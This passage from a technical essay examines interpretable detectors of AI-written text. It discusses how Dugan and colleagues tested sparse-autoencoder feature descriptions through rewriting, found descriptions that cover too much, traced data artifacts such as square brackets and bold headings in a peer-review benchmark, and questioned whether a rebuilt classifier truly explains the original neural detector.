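In the adapted version with the 0.85 threshold, the strongest sign of human writing is a comma just after a line break, which few people write. Kuznetsov and colleagues had already noticed these commas in COLING's human texts and suspected that they were left over from processing the data. The high F1 score on the new test sets does not show that the comma is a sound reason to call a text human. If those sets also contain such commas, they are less unfamiliar than they seem, and if they don't, the comma played no part in the good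 results. Naming the features did at least make this one visible, so an auditor could remove it.

### Rewriting a text to remove one feature

A feature can contribute to the score even if its description is wrong. To test both its contribution and its description, Dugan and colleagues took 500 human and 500 AI texts from each of two collections, COLING and a set of peer reviews. They gave a language model a text and the description of one active feature, and told it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the resulting change in the detector's score with the change from setting the feature to zero in the classifier.

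This test is stronger than most used on speech embeddings. It changes the input, and the editor works only from the description, so a completely wrong description should fail it.

Across features, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69–0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36–0.62 for general text. The predicted direction of change was correct for 89–99% of features in peer reviews and 60–81% in general text. Better descriptions also gave better predictions. In one of the peer-review detectors, the correlation rose from 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for the quarter with the highest.

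Some of the disagreement on general text comes from failed edits. One common feature responds to full stops and apostrophes, which an editor can hardly remove without making the text unrecognizable. The edits lowered its activation by only 1% of its typical value, too little for the test to measure any effect.

Edits aimed at one feature also change others. In the version adapted for general text, the targeted feature changed by an average of 0.37 of a typical activation, and the other active features by 0.14 each. About 100 features are active in a text. If they all have similar weight and change in random directions, their combined effect is about 0.14 × √100 = 1.4, almost four times that of the target. Averaging over ten texts, the minimum for including a feature, would reduce this to about 0.44, still more than 0.37.

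A rank correlation can also be high when the predicted effect sizes are far off. One feature in a peer-review detector responds to "is" and "are", and counts slightly as evidence of a human author. Removing the feature should have raised the AI score by 0.03, but the rewrites that removed it raised the score by 0.54.

Duplicate features may explain part of such gaps. The detector for GPT-4o's reviews has two features for the word "potential". The one at layer 17 adds 0.52 to the score on average, and the one at layer 7 adds 0.31. Setting the layer-17 feature to zero lowers the score by 0.52, but deleting the word from the text would remove both contributions and lower it by 0.83.

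The test can also succeed for the wrong reason. Features that count towards a human author occur mostly in human texts, and a rewrite by a language model may make any human text look more like AI writing. The score would then move in the predicted direction whichever of these features the editor removed. To rule this out, one could have the same model rewrite each text without touching the feature, and subtract the resulting change in score.

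### Descriptions that cover too much

Dugan and colleagues point out that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the description will get a perfect score.

The scoring method makes this harder to catch even if the data contain other Toms. It highlights the word that activates the feature in test passages where the feature is active, and a random word in passages where it is inactive. A 300-word text about a Tom whom nobody greets would be a useful counterexample, but the highlight has only a 1 in 300 chance of falling on his name. The language model will usually receive the text with some other word highlighted and correctly predict that the feature is inactive.

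The rewriting test also doesn't reveal when a description is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to "Hello Tom" but is described as responding to "Tom". An editor who removes "Tom" also removes "Hello Tom", so the feature switches off and the score changes as predicted. Adding the described property is more informative. If someone inserts "Tom" into texts without a greeting and the feature stays inactive, the description is too broad.

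In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect. The rest, to varying degrees, matched text that did not activate the feature.

One feature of the fine-tuned detector is described as "the phrase such as" and adds 0.49 to the AI score on average. Another is described as responding to "such as" when it introduces examples, and it subtracts 1.23. The phrase nearly always introduces examples, so if both descriptions were accurate, most uses would activate both features and lower the AI score overall. A writer who saw only the first feature in a list of reasons would conclude that the phrase raises the score. More likely, the two features respond to different contexts that the descriptions don't mention, or one partly corrects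 for the other, as suppressor variables do in linear models.

A feature's description can also be too narrow for the text being classified. In one example, the detector correctly classified a text by Llama 3 about a newborn's blood tests as AI-written, giving it a probability of 89%. A single feature contributed 2.10 of the total score of 2.14, and without it the probability would have been about 51%. Its description refers to filler phrases that language models use "when declining personal questions", which hardly fits this text, where the words that activated the feature include "Please note that" in a passage of medical advice.

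### Brackets and bold headings in peer reviews

The named features proved most useful on peer reviews, where accuracy was suspiciously high. The reviews come from a benchmark in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It contains 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences, half written by people and half by five language models. The best of the 18 existing detectors that Yu and colleagues tested caught only 45% of GPT-4o's reviews when allowed to flag 1% of human ones. But every classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained on the benchmark reached an F1 of at least 99.4%, even the one based on grammatical counts.

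They therefore looked at which features their detectors relied on. The table shows how many human and AI reviews activated some of these features. People wrote about 106,000 of the reviews, and each of the two models wrote as many.

| Description | AI model | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| Feedback or decisions on acceptance | GPT-4o | 229 | 96,612 |
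| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama 3.1 | 7 | 22,541 |
| Numbered items in parentheses in sections with questions | Llama 3.1 | 21 | 27,425 |

The way Yu and colleagues generated the reviews probably explains some of these cues. They asked the models to answer in JSON, a data format that puts lists in square brackets. They wanted plain text in each field, but a model that wrote a list anyway would have put brackets in the review. They also told the models which verdict on the paper to support, which may be why so many AI reviews discuss acceptance.

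Dugan and colleagues added a bold heading to each section of both the human and the AI reviews, partly to make such formatting less useful as a cue. The bold-heading feature in the table was still useful, presumably because it responds to headings that GPT-4o wrote itself, with a colon at the end.

A cue can be almost unique to AI text and still have a modest weight. The headings feature is about 4,900 times as common in GPT-4o's reviews as in human ones, yet it adds only 0.67 to the score on average, which roughly doubles the odds of AI authorship (e^0.67 ≈ 1.95). The classifier has many other cues, so it can work without a large weight on this one. Removing the formatting features would probably not make the task hard, since a version built from the original model, whose strongest cues are mostly words such as "clarity", "methodology" and "environments", reached 99.8%.

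Such accuracy can also be very specific to one generator. A neural classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on Claude's reviews caught 100% of other reviews by Claude but only 2.7% of Gemini's, at a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of human reviews.

### When a quirk counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should use such cues. According to Dugan and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) called formatting features spurious and recommended removing all of them. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk may belong in a detector if it appears consistently in AI text across contexts, and that developers should decide case by case.

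Dugan and colleagues' position is more convincing, because AI authorship is unlike an illness. Alzheimer's disease affects speech, but it doesn't cause the hum of a recording room. "AI-written" describes only where a text came from, so any trace that a language model reliably leaves, even a colon, is evidence of it, but a trace left by the researchers is not. The square brackets are a trace of the second kind, like the JPEG compression that identified real photographs, because a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a review in ordinary prose would not expect to get them.

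Telling the two kinds of trace apart requires varying the prompt, not just the model. A classifier built on the original Gemma and trained only on GPT-4o's reviews detected at least 99.9% of reviews by each of the other four models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. But all five models had received the same kind of prompt, so the result could reflect traits that language models share, side effects of the prompt, or both.

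Yu and colleagues varied the prompt and found little effect on detection. In one test, they told the models to refer to specific tables and related work, as human reviewers do, and the AUROC of two detectors changed by no more than 0.005. This supports their view that AI reviews differ systematically from human ones, but it has little bearing on the square brackets, because they added the new instructions to the original prompt, which asked for JSON. Also, neither detector had learned its cues from labelled reviews. One is an off-the-shelf method, and the other measures how similar a review is to AI reviews of the same paper. The relevant test would be to have the models write reviews in plain text, without a prescribed verdict, and then run the benchmark-trained classifiers on them.

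Some evidence from outside the benchmark supports the link between bold headings and AI. Headings and list markers also count towards AI in a detector for general text, but in another detector trained on the same texts, asterisks used for emphasis count towards a human author. AI text may therefore really tend to have bold headings, but "uses Markdown" is too crude a description of that tendency.

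Even a real pattern in language models' writing is evidence only as long as few people share it. If a conference gave its reviewers a template with bold headings that end in colons, the 11 human reviews with such headings could become thousands within a year. The detector would then start to flag reviews by people who had followed instructions, even though the language models hadn't changed.

### Which detector the explanation describes

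A more basic objection is that the named features explain a new classifier, not the neural detector that Dugan and colleagues started with. Similar accuracy does not make the two interchangeable. Two detectors that each classify 75% of texts correctly could disagree on as many as half of them if they made their mistakes on different texts.

The neural detector and the version rebuilt from its named features both learned from GPT-4o's peer reviews and scored almost perfectly on them, but their results differed on reviews by Claude. With both set to flag 5% of human reviews, the neural detector caught 96.9% of Claude's reviews and the rebuilt version caught 73.9%. The rebuilt version therefore missed at least 23% of Claude's reviews that the neural detector caught, so the named features don't adequately capture what the neural detector was responding to in those reviews.

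Dugan and colleagues propose using the rebuilt classifier instead of the neural detector. Its list of contributions would then describe the actual calculation behind the decision, which answers the objection for the final step. The version with adapted SAEs was also more accurate on the new COLING texts. However, a language model with about two billion parameters still computes each feature, so the step from words to activations remains as opaque as before, and readers have to rely on the feature descriptions for it.

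The reply also works only for institutions that replace their neural detector with the rebuilt one. A university that keeps its neural detector and uses the rebuilt one to explain the results could give an accused student reasons taken from a detector that would not have flagged the student's text.
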